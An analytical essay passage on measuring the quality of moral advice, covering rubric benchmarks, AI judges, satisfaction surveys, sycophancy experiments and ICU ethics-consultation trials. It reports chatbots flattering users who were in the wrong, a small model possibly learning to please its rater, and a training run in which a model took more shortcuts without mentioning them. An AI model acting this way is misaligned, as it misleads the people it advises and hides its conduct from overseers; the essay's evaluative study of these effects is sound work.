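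Length complicates the scoring. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote longer traces and so met more criteria. The researchers also report a length-corrected score, which divides the raw score by the average number of characters. This correction is harsh, because a 2,000-character answer needs twice the raw score of a 1,000-character answer to tie with it. It can favor a shorter answer that leaves out three of the five things a son needs to hear about his mother's situation.

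### Whether the models or the rubrics fall short

The researchers also had philosophers write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, with one group defending one conclusion and another group defending the opposite. The two sets of answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that advice can be scored without dictating the verdict. Since good answers by philosophers earned only a little more than half the marks, a model with a similar score may not be doing badly.

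The same exercise included deliberately low- and medium-quality answers. *Notes on MoReBench*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the rubrics distinguished bad reasoning from good but did not reliably separate medium from high quality. Raters who used ECQAT to score consultation records had much the same problem, even though its scale is far simpler.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the models' apparent weakness comes from the rubrics. They gave models the philosophers' own task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. When the same models answered the dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify most of the relevant considerations but don't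 include them all in one answer, and that a good answer needn't do so.

The second half of that seems right. An adviser who recited 23 considerations to the son would be a bad adviser. But four small models did almost as well at writing rubrics, capturing between 81% and 86%, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, is tiny by current standards. When they answered the dilemmas, they scored only 53 to 58. So either listing considerations is easy, or the AI judge counted matches too loosely. To find out, the judge could compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for an unrelated dilemma. If it still found half the content there, 89% would be much less impressive.

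Zhu and Lazar then compared the human-written criteria with the models' criteria. One dilemma is about a student who wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The philosopher's criterion required an honest assessment of whether a small dorm room would be suitable and humane for a large, active dog. A model's criterion required only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The AI judge decided that the same answer failed the philosopher's criterion but met the model's. Across 5,181 matched pairs of criteria, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%.

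*MoReBench*'s instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified many of the human-written criteria as too specific for this and rewrote 44% of them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the rewrites are clearly fairer. One criterion had required the answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward, which plenty of good answers would leave out. But general criteria are also easier to satisfy with general remarks. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. If a small model scores about the same as a leading one, the test can show that both meet a minimum but can't do much to rank them.

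I think Zhu and Lazar show that the original scores don't establish that models reason badly about morality. Their case that models reason well is less convincing, and they acknowledge that this kind of rubric can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations in the answer.

### Failing unsafe advice first

A rubric can avoid the problem of the guilt-inducing speech by treating serious faults separately. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, a study of reproductive ethics in China. They gave eight models 906 open-ended questions based on Chinese regulations on matters such as fertility treatment and sperm banks. An answer failed if it was factually wrong, broke the regulations, encouraged illegal or unsafe behavior, or left out a necessary warning. Only answers that passed could earn points for identifying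 the ethical problem, citing a norm, giving practical suggestions and showing empathy.

The study's abstract reports unsafe or misleading advice at rates "reaching 29.91%", which is the rate for the worst model, DeepSeek-R1 7B. The average across all eight models was about 14%. The much larger version of DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 3.75%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.75%. These models are old now, and the study judged answers against Chinese regulation, so some of the answers that failed might have been acceptable advice in another country.

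A total score can hide large differences between the individual quality points. The larger DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score and cited a norm in 736 of its answers, but it got the empathy point in only 21, even though a phrase like "I understand how you feel" was enough. GPT-4 Turbo cited a norm in only 7. Someone choosing a chatbot for couples facing infertility would want to see those figures separately. They should also be wary of the empathy score, since a developer could raise it to nearly 100% by adding one sentence to every answer.

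### AI systems as raters

Having experts apply thousands of criteria to every new model would be too expensive, so all of these studies used AI judges. *MoReBench* checked its judges fairly carefully. Two human experts graded answers from three models on 100 dilemmas and agreed well on whether each criterion was met (kappa 0.75). *MoReBench* then compared 12 AI judges with the human labels using F1, a score that penalizes both wrongly giving credit and wrongly withholding it. The best judge, GPT-5, scored 77.5 and cost $156 to run. The paper chose a smaller open model, GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91.

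F1 and kappa can be compared only roughly. If about half of the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.75 would mean the two experts agreed on about 88% of them, while an F1 of 76 would mean the AI judge agreed with an expert on about 76%. The F1 of 76 is for the subset of answers the judge did worst on, so its average was presumably higher. Still, the AI judge was probably a noticeably worse rater than a second expert would have been.

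Accuracy can also vary a lot between similar raters. Xu and colleagues trained a version of the model QwQ to apply their six-part rubric, and it was right 88.5% of the time on average. An overlapping team trained the same base model for nearly the same rubric, and *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (Jin, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 97% accuracy on every part. Six experts had first labeled answers from 12 models. Some of the improvement may be due to better training data. But the team built part of that data from cases where another AI model had agreed with the experts. If they selected the test cases the same way, the test would have left out the hardest ones.

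Jin and colleagues then used their rater to pick training examples for a small model, and the rater scored that model above one almost a hundred times its size. The small model may well have improved, but it may also have learned to produce what this particular rater scores highly, and only people or an unrelated rater could tell the difference.

When bad answers are rare, an accuracy of around 90% isn't good enough. Suppose an AI rater reads 1,000 answers, 40 of which are unsafe. It catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 36 unsafe answers and 48 safe ones and report a failure rate of 8.4%, more than double the true rate. An auditor who knows the rater's error rates can correct for this:

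true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 4%. The correction requires precise error rates, which take many human ratings to estimate. In Xu and colleagues' study, the two safest models had 34 and 43 flagged answers, and the rater was wrong on about 10% of its judgments about compliance alone. I wouldn't conclude anything from that gap. The gap between 3.75% and 29.91% is large enough that it is almost certainly real.

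AI raters also differ in how strict they are. When Zhu and Lazar asked three models which of the philosophers' criteria were general enough, GPT-5.4 approved 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57% and Kimi K2.5 70%. All three gave the human criteria lower marks than any of the 14 sets written by AI. Perhaps the human criteria were worse, since philosophers get tired and don't always follow instructions exactly. But AI raters may also prefer text that resembles their own, and agreement among the three doesn't rule that out.

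To calibrate an AI rater properly, an auditor would first have several trained people score the same sample of answers independently, and would report how well their scores agree. The auditor would then check how well the AI rater agrees with each person, and count its false passes separately from its false failures. The sample should include answers from every model and on every type of question in the audit, because the rater's accuracy may vary, for example between questions about fertility clinics and questions about family quarrels.

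Planting faults in the answers would make the check more demanding. The auditor could take a good answer to the son and delete the suggestion that he ask his mother what she wants, or add a line encouraging him to mention how disappointed his daughter will be. A competent rater should mark both versions down. The auditor could also pad a poor answer with fluent paragraphs about dignity and compassion, which should not improve its score. The auditor would have to repeat these tests whenever the rater is updated, just as for the models it rates.

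### Whether the record shows how the advice came about

A consultation record is the consultant's own account of her work, so its score may not reflect how well she did that work. A consultant who decided what to recommend on her way to the consultation can still write up the question, the facts and the analysis in the right order afterward, and the note could earn a 4. A colleague who spent an hour with the patient but wrote only three hurried lines might get a 1.

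Good software can narrow this gap. In the VA's ECWeb system, as described in Relias Media's *Web-based ethics consult serves as best practice*, a consultant who should have visited the patient but didn't would see a pop-up question about why. The system also had reminders and space for working notes, so consultants could build up the record during the case. But detailed records take time, and some consultants will avoid them. *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation* reports that another VA database had 26 fields to fill in per case, and that some ethicists stopped documenting their consultations. Ethicists at 1,300 facilities entered 1,498 consultations in 2023, barely more than one per facility. A scored sample of those records would leave out the consultations that nobody wrote up, which may well have been the hurried ones.

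Chatbots have an advantage here because the transcript is a complete record of the conversation. An auditor can see whether the chatbot asked about the mother's wishes and what it did with the answer, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty.

The transcript is much weaker evidence of why the chatbot gave the advice. Thinking traces don't solve this, because for closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, outsiders can usually see only summaries of them. *MoReBench* also found only a loose relationship between the quality of a model's traces and the quality of its final answers. The correlation was 0.21 for the ordinary scores and 0.47 for the length-corrected ones, and neither was statistically significant.

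Grading the traces could make them even less informative if developers then train models to get better grades. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

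A score for stated reasons is therefore best treated as a score for the explanation. It is still useful, because the son has to understand the advice before he can use it or argue with it. Changing the facts of the case is a better way to test what drives the advice.

### Which scores an audit could defend

Scoring written records transfers to AI moral advice if the scores are coarse. An auditor could defend a pass-or-fail verdict on each conversation, with a separate, automatic failure for advice outside the acceptable range. Trained people should set the standard, and at least three of them should read any borderline answer. An AI rater can rate most of the other answers once the auditor has measured its errors against the human ratings. The published results should include the rubric, the agreement among the human raters, the AI rater's false passes and false failures, and some of the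 answers the raters disagreed about.

Detailed criteria are still useful for telling a developer what to fix, such as a chatbot never asking what the patient wants, but the scores shouldn't be added up to rank chatbots. With methods like these, an auditor could credibly report that one chatbot gave unacceptable advice in 4% of conversations and another in 15%. But if the auditor reported moral reasoning scores of 74 and 72, a different rater could easily reverse the order.

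## Asking the people who were advised

Even a careful rater can't tell from a transcript whether the son understood what the chatbot told him, or from a consultation record whether his mother felt hurried, so it is simpler to ask them. Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure about ethics advice and one of the most common measures in studies of ethics services.

### What hospital surveys found

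In a 2003 trial in the intensive care units of several US hospitals, 87% of participants said ethics consultation was helpful. This is hard to interpret because only people who have had a consultation can say whether it helped, so there is no control group. People may also say it helped out of politeness to someone who spent an hour with them during a terrible week.

A later trial avoided this problem by asking about satisfaction with care, which people can rate whether or not an ethicist was involved. It tested proactive consultation, in which the ethicist looks for possible conflicts instead of waiting for a request. Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?*, a summary of a 2019 review of such trials, gives the share of people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5:

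| Who answered | Usual care | Proactive consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses and physicians (365 people) | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| Patients or their surrogates (275 people) | 83.6% | 74.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as very low. But the trial was too small to rule out a real difference. If the two groups were about the same size, the result for patients and surrogates is compatible with anything from a drop of about 18 percentage points to a gain of 1. Proactive consultation may have made patients and surrogates noticeably less satisfied while pleasing the staff, and a hospital that surveyed only its clinicians, who are much easier to reach, would miss that dissatisfaction.

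### When people dislike the result

Families might be less satisfied because the consultations were bad, but people may also mark down a fair process when they dislike its result. Suppose the mother in the running case says on the agreed date that she wants to stop. The consultant has seen her alone, listened to her son at length and explained why the decision is hers. Her son loses her sooner than he had hoped and gives the consultant 2 out of 5.

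This makes it hard to compare consultants. Suppose 90% of families are satisfied when they get the result they wanted and 50% when they don't. A consultant whose cases end as the family wished 80% of the time will satisfy 82% of families. An equally good colleague may see more patients who refuse what their families want. If only half of that colleague's cases end as the family wished, the satisfaction rate will be 70%, and the difference will be due entirely to caseload.

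The nearest evidence comes from research on algorithms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people judged algorithms as fairer and more trustworthy after favorable outcomes. People probably judge ethicists in the same way.

An assessor can reduce the problem by asking people which result they wanted and comparing only those who were equally pleased or disappointed with the result they got. ASBH's advice to ask about experience rather than satisfaction should also help, though someone angry about the result may remember being interrupted more often than they were. Neither method helps with people who never answer. The patient's view of the consultation matters most, but in the running case she may well die before the survey arrives.

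### Twenty-six possible benefits

Researchers can also use a survey to find out what specifically people gained. Svantesson, Karlsson and colleagues (2014) developed the Euro-MCD questionnaire for this purpose in *Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation*. Moral case deliberation is a form of ethics support in which health care staff discuss a real case from their own work. A facilitator keeps the discussion systematic but doesn't act as an expert or recommend anything.

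The questionnaire lists 26 possible benefits in six groups:

| Group | Items | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 5 | Managing the stress of ethically difficult situations better |
| Collaboration | 5 | Handling disagreements with co-workers more constructively |
| Moral reflexivity | 5 | Seeing a situation from different perspectives |
| Moral attitude | 5 | Becoming more aware of one's own preconceived notions |
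| Organizational impact | 3 | Examining workplace policies more critically |
| Concrete results | 3 | Finding more courses of action |

Before their first deliberation, staff rate how important each benefit is. After several deliberations, they rate its importance again, along with how much they experienced it in the meetings and afterward in their daily work. They also pick the five most important benefits. The researchers added that question because people rated most of the benefits as very important.

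This is much more useful than a satisfaction score because it can show the facilitator what to work on. For example, staff may say that they now see cases from more perspectives but have found no new courses of action.

To build the questionnaire, Svantesson and colleagues collected 96 possible items from the literature and cut them to 48. They then asked a panel of 13 ethicists and ethics researchers from six European countries to sort the items into groups and rate their relevance. The panel's first sorting produced only 25% agreement. The panel rated the relevance of 102 items, including discarded ones, and agreed that ten were highly relevant and 37 were not. After more rounds and revisions, 26 items remained.

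Next, 73 people, mostly health care staff, rated how clear and relevant the items were. Many of them also explained each item in their own words so that the researchers could find misunderstandings. The researchers revised the wording after each of seven steps. Out of a maximum of 1, the clarity index rose from 0.71 to 0.96 and the relevance index from 0.70 to 0.95, but the relevance index among French participants was only 0.77.

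These results support the instrument's content validity, meaning that its questions are understandable and cover the right subjects. They don't show that someone who reports a benefit has gained it. Only 15 of the 73 had taken part in a moral case deliberation, so most were judging whether the questions sounded relevant. Svantesson and colleagues called the instrument tentative and planned a field study. They acknowledged that it measures people's experiences, not objective outcomes such as sick leave.

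The item about reaching consensus remained contentious. Some participants thought consensus was necessary because staff have to do something for the patient in front of them. Others objected that the consensus might be unethical. A team could agree to ignore a patient's refusal and then truthfully report that it had achieved this benefit.

Several items would suit the son better than a satisfaction question. An auditor could ask whether the conversation helped him see the situation from his mother's perspective or made him listen more seriously to his sister. But these questions rely on him to notice such changes in himself and report them accurately.

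### Rating a chatbot against an ethicist

Most studies of how people rate AI moral advice have asked outsiders. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above human ones on almost every dimension. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, which isn't a demanding comparison, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

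Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a stronger human comparison. In their first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of ordinary people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder reports that they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

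In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He thought it wrongheaded to treat the average of their judgments as more reliable than Appiah's. His objection is a good reason not to conclude from the ratings that GPT-4o gives better advice, but they are still evidence of how people perceive its advice.

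Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these concerns in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen Appiah's answers in training. They also gave the model one of his replies to imitate, which made the two sets of answers more alike in style. Their pilot study in 2023 included 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and 17 experts (clergy and academics).

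The raters didn't know who had written the advice. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, which is indistinguishable from zero (0.08 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small). When raters had to choose between the two answers, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% for the online group, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students). Only the online group's preference was statistically significant. There were few experts, so their result mainly shows that they didn't find GPT-4's advice obviously worse.

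The main experiment, with 642 people, varied what they knew about the source:

| What participants saw | Preferred the AI |
| --- | --- |
| Only the dilemma, with a choice between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, labeled by source | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabeled | 53.7% |

The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% (odds ratio 2.62) suggests that people became less averse to AI advice once they had read some. But the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in wording may explain part of the increase. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled advice (odds ratio 1.38) doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same question.

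The usefulness ratings show the effect of labels more clearly. Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's with labels and 0.11 points lower without them, so the labels shifted the gap by 0.39 points. Other studies have found similar effects. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people agreed more with justifications they believed to be human, regardless of who wrote them. An auditor who surveyed a hospital's patients about its ethicist and its chatbot would therefore be measuring the patients' opinion of chatbots as well as the advice itself.

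In four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less likely to prefer the AI after reading its advice. These tended to be less emotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. A clear verdict may be right for a question about beach gear, but if people favor definite verdicts in general, they will give lower ratings to an adviser who follows the facilitation model and leaves the choice to the patient.

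None of these raters had asked for the advice or had to live with its consequences. The son has a stake in the answer and prefers a particular one, which is likely to affect his rating much more than a label does.

### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when people involved in a conflict rate sycophantic advice, which tells them that they were right. The 2025 preprint reports two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

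They first measured how common such advice was. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In two experiments, participants imagined that they were the poster in one of these conflicts, then read a reply by GPT-4o that said they were in the right or in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a human or an AI. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

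The table gives the effect of receiving the flattering advice instead of the critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
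| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred flattering advice, even though it made them less willing to repair the conflict. Their agreement that they should apologize, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves fell by 10% to 28%, while their ratings of the advice's quality rose by 9% to 15%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

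Asking people whether the advice was fair wouldn't have caught this. Participants called the flattering AI "objective" and "honest", and according to the preprint they mentioned its objectivity about as often as people who had received criticism did. When they thought an AI had written the same text, they rated its quality lower and trusted it less, but it influenced their judgment just as much, as in Landes and colleagues' experiments.

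In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, which is a fairly good reason to call the flattering advice worse. The real conflicts are less clear, because some of those people were probably right and apologizing might have been a mistake. The critical AI was not a good adviser either, since it was instructed to disapprove no matter what they said. Part of the difference in ratings may come from a reasonable dislike of being scolded without regard to the facts of the case.

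### Flattery compared with neutral advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They also used GPT-4o, in five studies with 3,075 people.

In one study, 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

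In another study, 391 people rated four kinds of support from either the flattering or the neutral AI. The flattering AI scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54), on recognizing their strengths (d = 0.73) and on giving them certainty (d = 0.39). It did not score significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). I find this the most encouraging result for surveys, because when the questions were specific, people didn't credit the flattering AI with information it hadn't provided. An auditor who asks separately about warmth and information will therefore learn more than one who asks about overall quality.

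A three-week study with 1,364 people suggests that surveying people right after each conversation can miss effects that develop slowly. Participants talked with their assigned AI about personal matters in 12 sessions. Those with the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and intended more strongly to follow the advice. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with real people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent about as much time with them.

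In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. They didn't measure willingness to apologize, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' Reddit results. But the neutral comparison raises the possibility that some of the effect in those results came from the critical AI making people more contrite, rather than from the flattering AI making them less so.

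Both teams told GPT-4o how to behave, so their experiments show how people respond to flattery, not how much current chatbots flatter. Developers have a reason to care about the difference, because they use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's possible answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential to disempower the user higher.

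### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a survey's wording can affect which advice people choose more often. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, trained models to give less direct answers to personal questions, for example by offering information to help people decide instead of giving a verdict. They then asked 198 people to choose between these answers and the originals. People chose the less direct answer 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53.1% of the time when asked which would help someone "develop their own interpretation". The difference between the two results is statistically significant, although the 53.1% isn't significantly different from an even split.

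The same paper gives a reason to be careful with questions that ask people about their own habits. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories and said how they thought they used AI. Only 12 correctly named their most common kind of personal request. As a group, they thought that asking the AI to decide for them was their third most common kind, but it was the most common. Afterward, only six of the 52 said they would lean toward an AI that told them what to do. A questionnaire like the Euro-MCD relies on self-knowledge that most of these people lacked, so an auditor should check the answers against transcripts wherever possible.

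### What user ratings are good for

Evaluators can easily survey people who get moral advice from AI, but the surveys measure only the users' experience, such as whether they found the advice clear, felt heard, and could get help when they needed it. That experience matters because even good advice doesn't help the son if he can't understand it, and a chatbot that lectures him may drive him away before he hears that the decision is his mother's.

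The auditor can ask the son to say in his own words who decides about the treatment, rather than ask him whether the advice was clear. To assess access, the auditor needs to reach people who gave up or never tried, since a survey at the end of the chat misses them. Every chatbot in a comparison should get the same questions and the same label. Some users should get a second survey weeks later, when they know how the conversation with their mother went.

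Ratings can't show whether the advice was within the acceptable range, or whether it was fair to people who weren't in the conversation. A hospital can survey the patient, the son, the daughter and the nurse, and notice if only one of them is happy. A chatbot's ratings normally come only from the person who asked for advice. An auditor could partly correct this by recruiting pairs, such as siblings or couples, who are in a real disagreement. One would ask the chatbot for advice and both would rate the answer. If the advice is fair, the other person's ratings shouldn't be far below the user's.

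Auditors should pay more attention to low ratings than to high ones. If many people say they felt pressured or confused, something is probably wrong, and the auditor should read those conversations. A high rating is weak evidence of good advice and should never offset a failure on another test. When raters fail a conversation that the user rated highly, the auditor should treat the fault as more urgent, because that user is unlikely to complain and quite likely to follow the advice.

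## Measuring the effects on patients and decisions

If people are likely to follow advice that flatters them, it matters how following it affects them and people like the mother in the running case, who never sees the advice. Researchers have studied the effects of ethics consultation with randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to a consultation or to usual care. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the consultation.

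### Four trials in intensive care

In the largest trial, Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) enrolled 551 patients in the intensive care units of seven US hospitals. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes the procedure. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values, such as a family wanting aggressive treatment that the team thought futile. If a patient was assigned to the consultation group, the researchers asked the treating physician for permission. If the physician agreed, the consultation followed the usual steps.

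Among patients who died before discharge, those in the consultation group spent 2.95 fewer days in the hospital (8.66 compared with 11.62), 1.44 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Days on artificial nutrition and hydration did not differ significantly. A summary of the trial, *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004), reports no change in outcomes for survivors.

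The consultations may have had a larger effect than these differences suggest, because many patients didn't get the care they were randomly assigned. In the consultation group, 211 of the 278 patients (76%) had a consultation, but so did 77 of the 273 patients in the usual care group (28%). The researchers were right to compare the groups as assigned, since doctors who refuse a consultation may have different patients from doctors who accept one. But the share of patients who had a consultation differed by only 48 percentage points between the groups, so the effect of having one could be about twice the measured effect.

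Whether there was any effect is also less certain than the trial's p-values suggest. The Cochrane review *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (2019) calculated its own confidence interval for the difference in intensive care days, from 3.38 fewer to 0.50 more. This interval includes zero, although the trial reported p = 0.03. Two statistical methods can disagree like this when a few patients have very long stays.

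Schneiderman's group had published a pilot with 70 patients in 2000. Among those who died, patients in the consultation group spent nine fewer days in intensive care and 7.7 fewer on a ventilator. Small trials often produce large differences by chance, and the much smaller effect in the 2003 trial suggests that the pilot did.

Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested earlier involvement by an ethicist at a San Francisco hospital. The ethicist joined the care of patients who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. There were 174 patients in this group and 210 in usual care. Among those who died, the ethicist's involvement made no significant difference to days in the hospital (23 compared with 21), days in intensive care (11 in both groups), days on a ventilator or cost. The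 Cochrane reviewers suggest that the result differed from Schneiderman's because his consultants came only when someone had identified a possible conflict. This is plausible, since some patients in the 2013 study may have had no conflict for the ethicist to help resolve.

The smallest trial had the most dramatic results. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) randomized 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan after a doctor or nurse had asked for a consultation. Among all patients, including those who died, the median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 days without. But the median stay after the conflict began was 7 days with consultation and 21 without, a difference of only 14 days. Medians don't subtract exactly, but most of the 45-day difference in total stay seems to have arisen before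 the conflict, when no consultation could have affected it. The groups probably differed from the start, which can easily happen with 62 patients.

Chen and colleagues also report that 85% of the consultation group reached a consensus about the goal of care, compared with 24% of the usual care group. But they defined consensus differently for the two groups. In usual care, the patient or family had to agree with the staff. In the consultation group, someone only had to follow one of the acceptable options the consultant had suggested. By the second definition, the running case would end in consensus whether the mother stopped treatment now or waited, even if her son cut off contact with the doctors.

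| Trial | Patients | Deaths with consultation | Deaths with usual care | Difference in intensive care days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schneiderman and colleagues, 2000 | 70 | 60% | 60% | −9 (patients who died) |
| Schneiderman and colleagues, 2003 | 551 | 63% | 58% | −1.44 (patients who died) |
| Andereck and colleagues | 384 | 32% | 25% | 0 (patients who died) |
| Chen and colleagues | 62 | 79% | 72% | −13 (all patients) |

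None of the trials found a significant difference in mortality, but consultation may still have affected it. When the Cochrane reviewers pooled all four trials, the risk of death was 10% higher with consultation, with a confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher. In the Relias Media article, the critical care physician Uday Nanavaty says the difference in the 2003 trial might have been significant in a larger study. He adds that such a result would support people who suspect that ethics consultation is a pretext for "pulling the plug".

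### The problem with counting only patients who died

Three of the four trials measured length of treatment only in patients who died before discharge. The researchers wanted to know whether consultation spares dying patients long, pointless treatment, and survivors' treatment evidently wasn't pointless. But nobody knows at the start who will die, and consultation may affect which patients die.

Suppose that 58 of 100 patients die under usual care, after an average of 7.86 days in intensive care. Consultation changes nothing for these 58, but it leads five other patients, who would have survived, to stop treatment and die after two days in intensive care. The average stay among the 63 who now die is (58 × 7.86 + 5 × 2) / 63, or about 7.4 days. Consultation would appear to have shortened intensive care by about half a day per dying patient, although the original 58 spent just as long there.

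These figures are close to those of the 2003 trial, so extra deaths could account for about a third of its 1.44-day difference. They couldn't easily account for all of it, because even if the five patients had died immediately, the average would have fallen by only 0.6 days.

Research on related ways of helping families make decisions shows the same pattern. The meta-analysis *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled trials of several kinds of support, including ethics consultation. Among patients who died, the support shortened intensive care by 2.11 days. Among all patients, the difference was 0.79 days and was not statistically significant. A hospital manager who relied on the figure for patients who died would expect to free up far more beds than the result for all patients supports.

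A simpler problem with measuring hospital days is that a stay ends when the patient dies, so for patients who died in the hospital, a reduction of 2.95 days means they died about three days sooner. That may have been a great kindness to someone in pain who had asked to stop treatment, but it would have been a serious loss to someone waiting for a daughter's flight to land.

Researchers can avoid the statistical problem by keeping every patient in the analysis. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, a trial in 11 US hospitals, measured length of stay for everyone and coded each death as the longest stay. A treatment then can't appear to shorten stays by making patients die sooner. But this coding treats every death as the worst possible result, even when the patient had firmly refused further treatment and her refusal was respected.

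### Whether fewer days of treatment are better

Andereck and colleagues define "nonbeneficial treatment" as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. The label therefore depends on an outcome that doctors learn only later. Of the 384 patients in the trial, 276 (72%) survived, so it was reasonable to continue treating a typical patient on the fifth day. The 108 who died received much the same treatment as the survivors, but the researchers classified it as nonbeneficial because those patients died.

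Treatment can also benefit a patient who dies. If the mother in the running case waits two weeks for her children's sake and then dies, the definition counts 14 days of nonbeneficial treatment. She chose those days and may have thought them worthwhile. A consultant who respected her choice would score worse than one who talked her into stopping on the first afternoon, even though the facilitation model forbids that kind of steering.

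Fewer days of treatment are thus an improvement only if the patient didn't want the treatment or it couldn't help her. The Cochrane reviewers also note that some of the treatment before death was probably what the patients wanted. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying young woman asking her son-in-law, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

Mortality is also hard to interpret. A higher death rate could mean that consultants pressed patients to give up treatment, or that they helped patients who had wanted to stop all along. To tell these apart, researchers would have to know what the patients wanted, and the trials didn't collect that information.

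### The reviewers' verdict and the studies since

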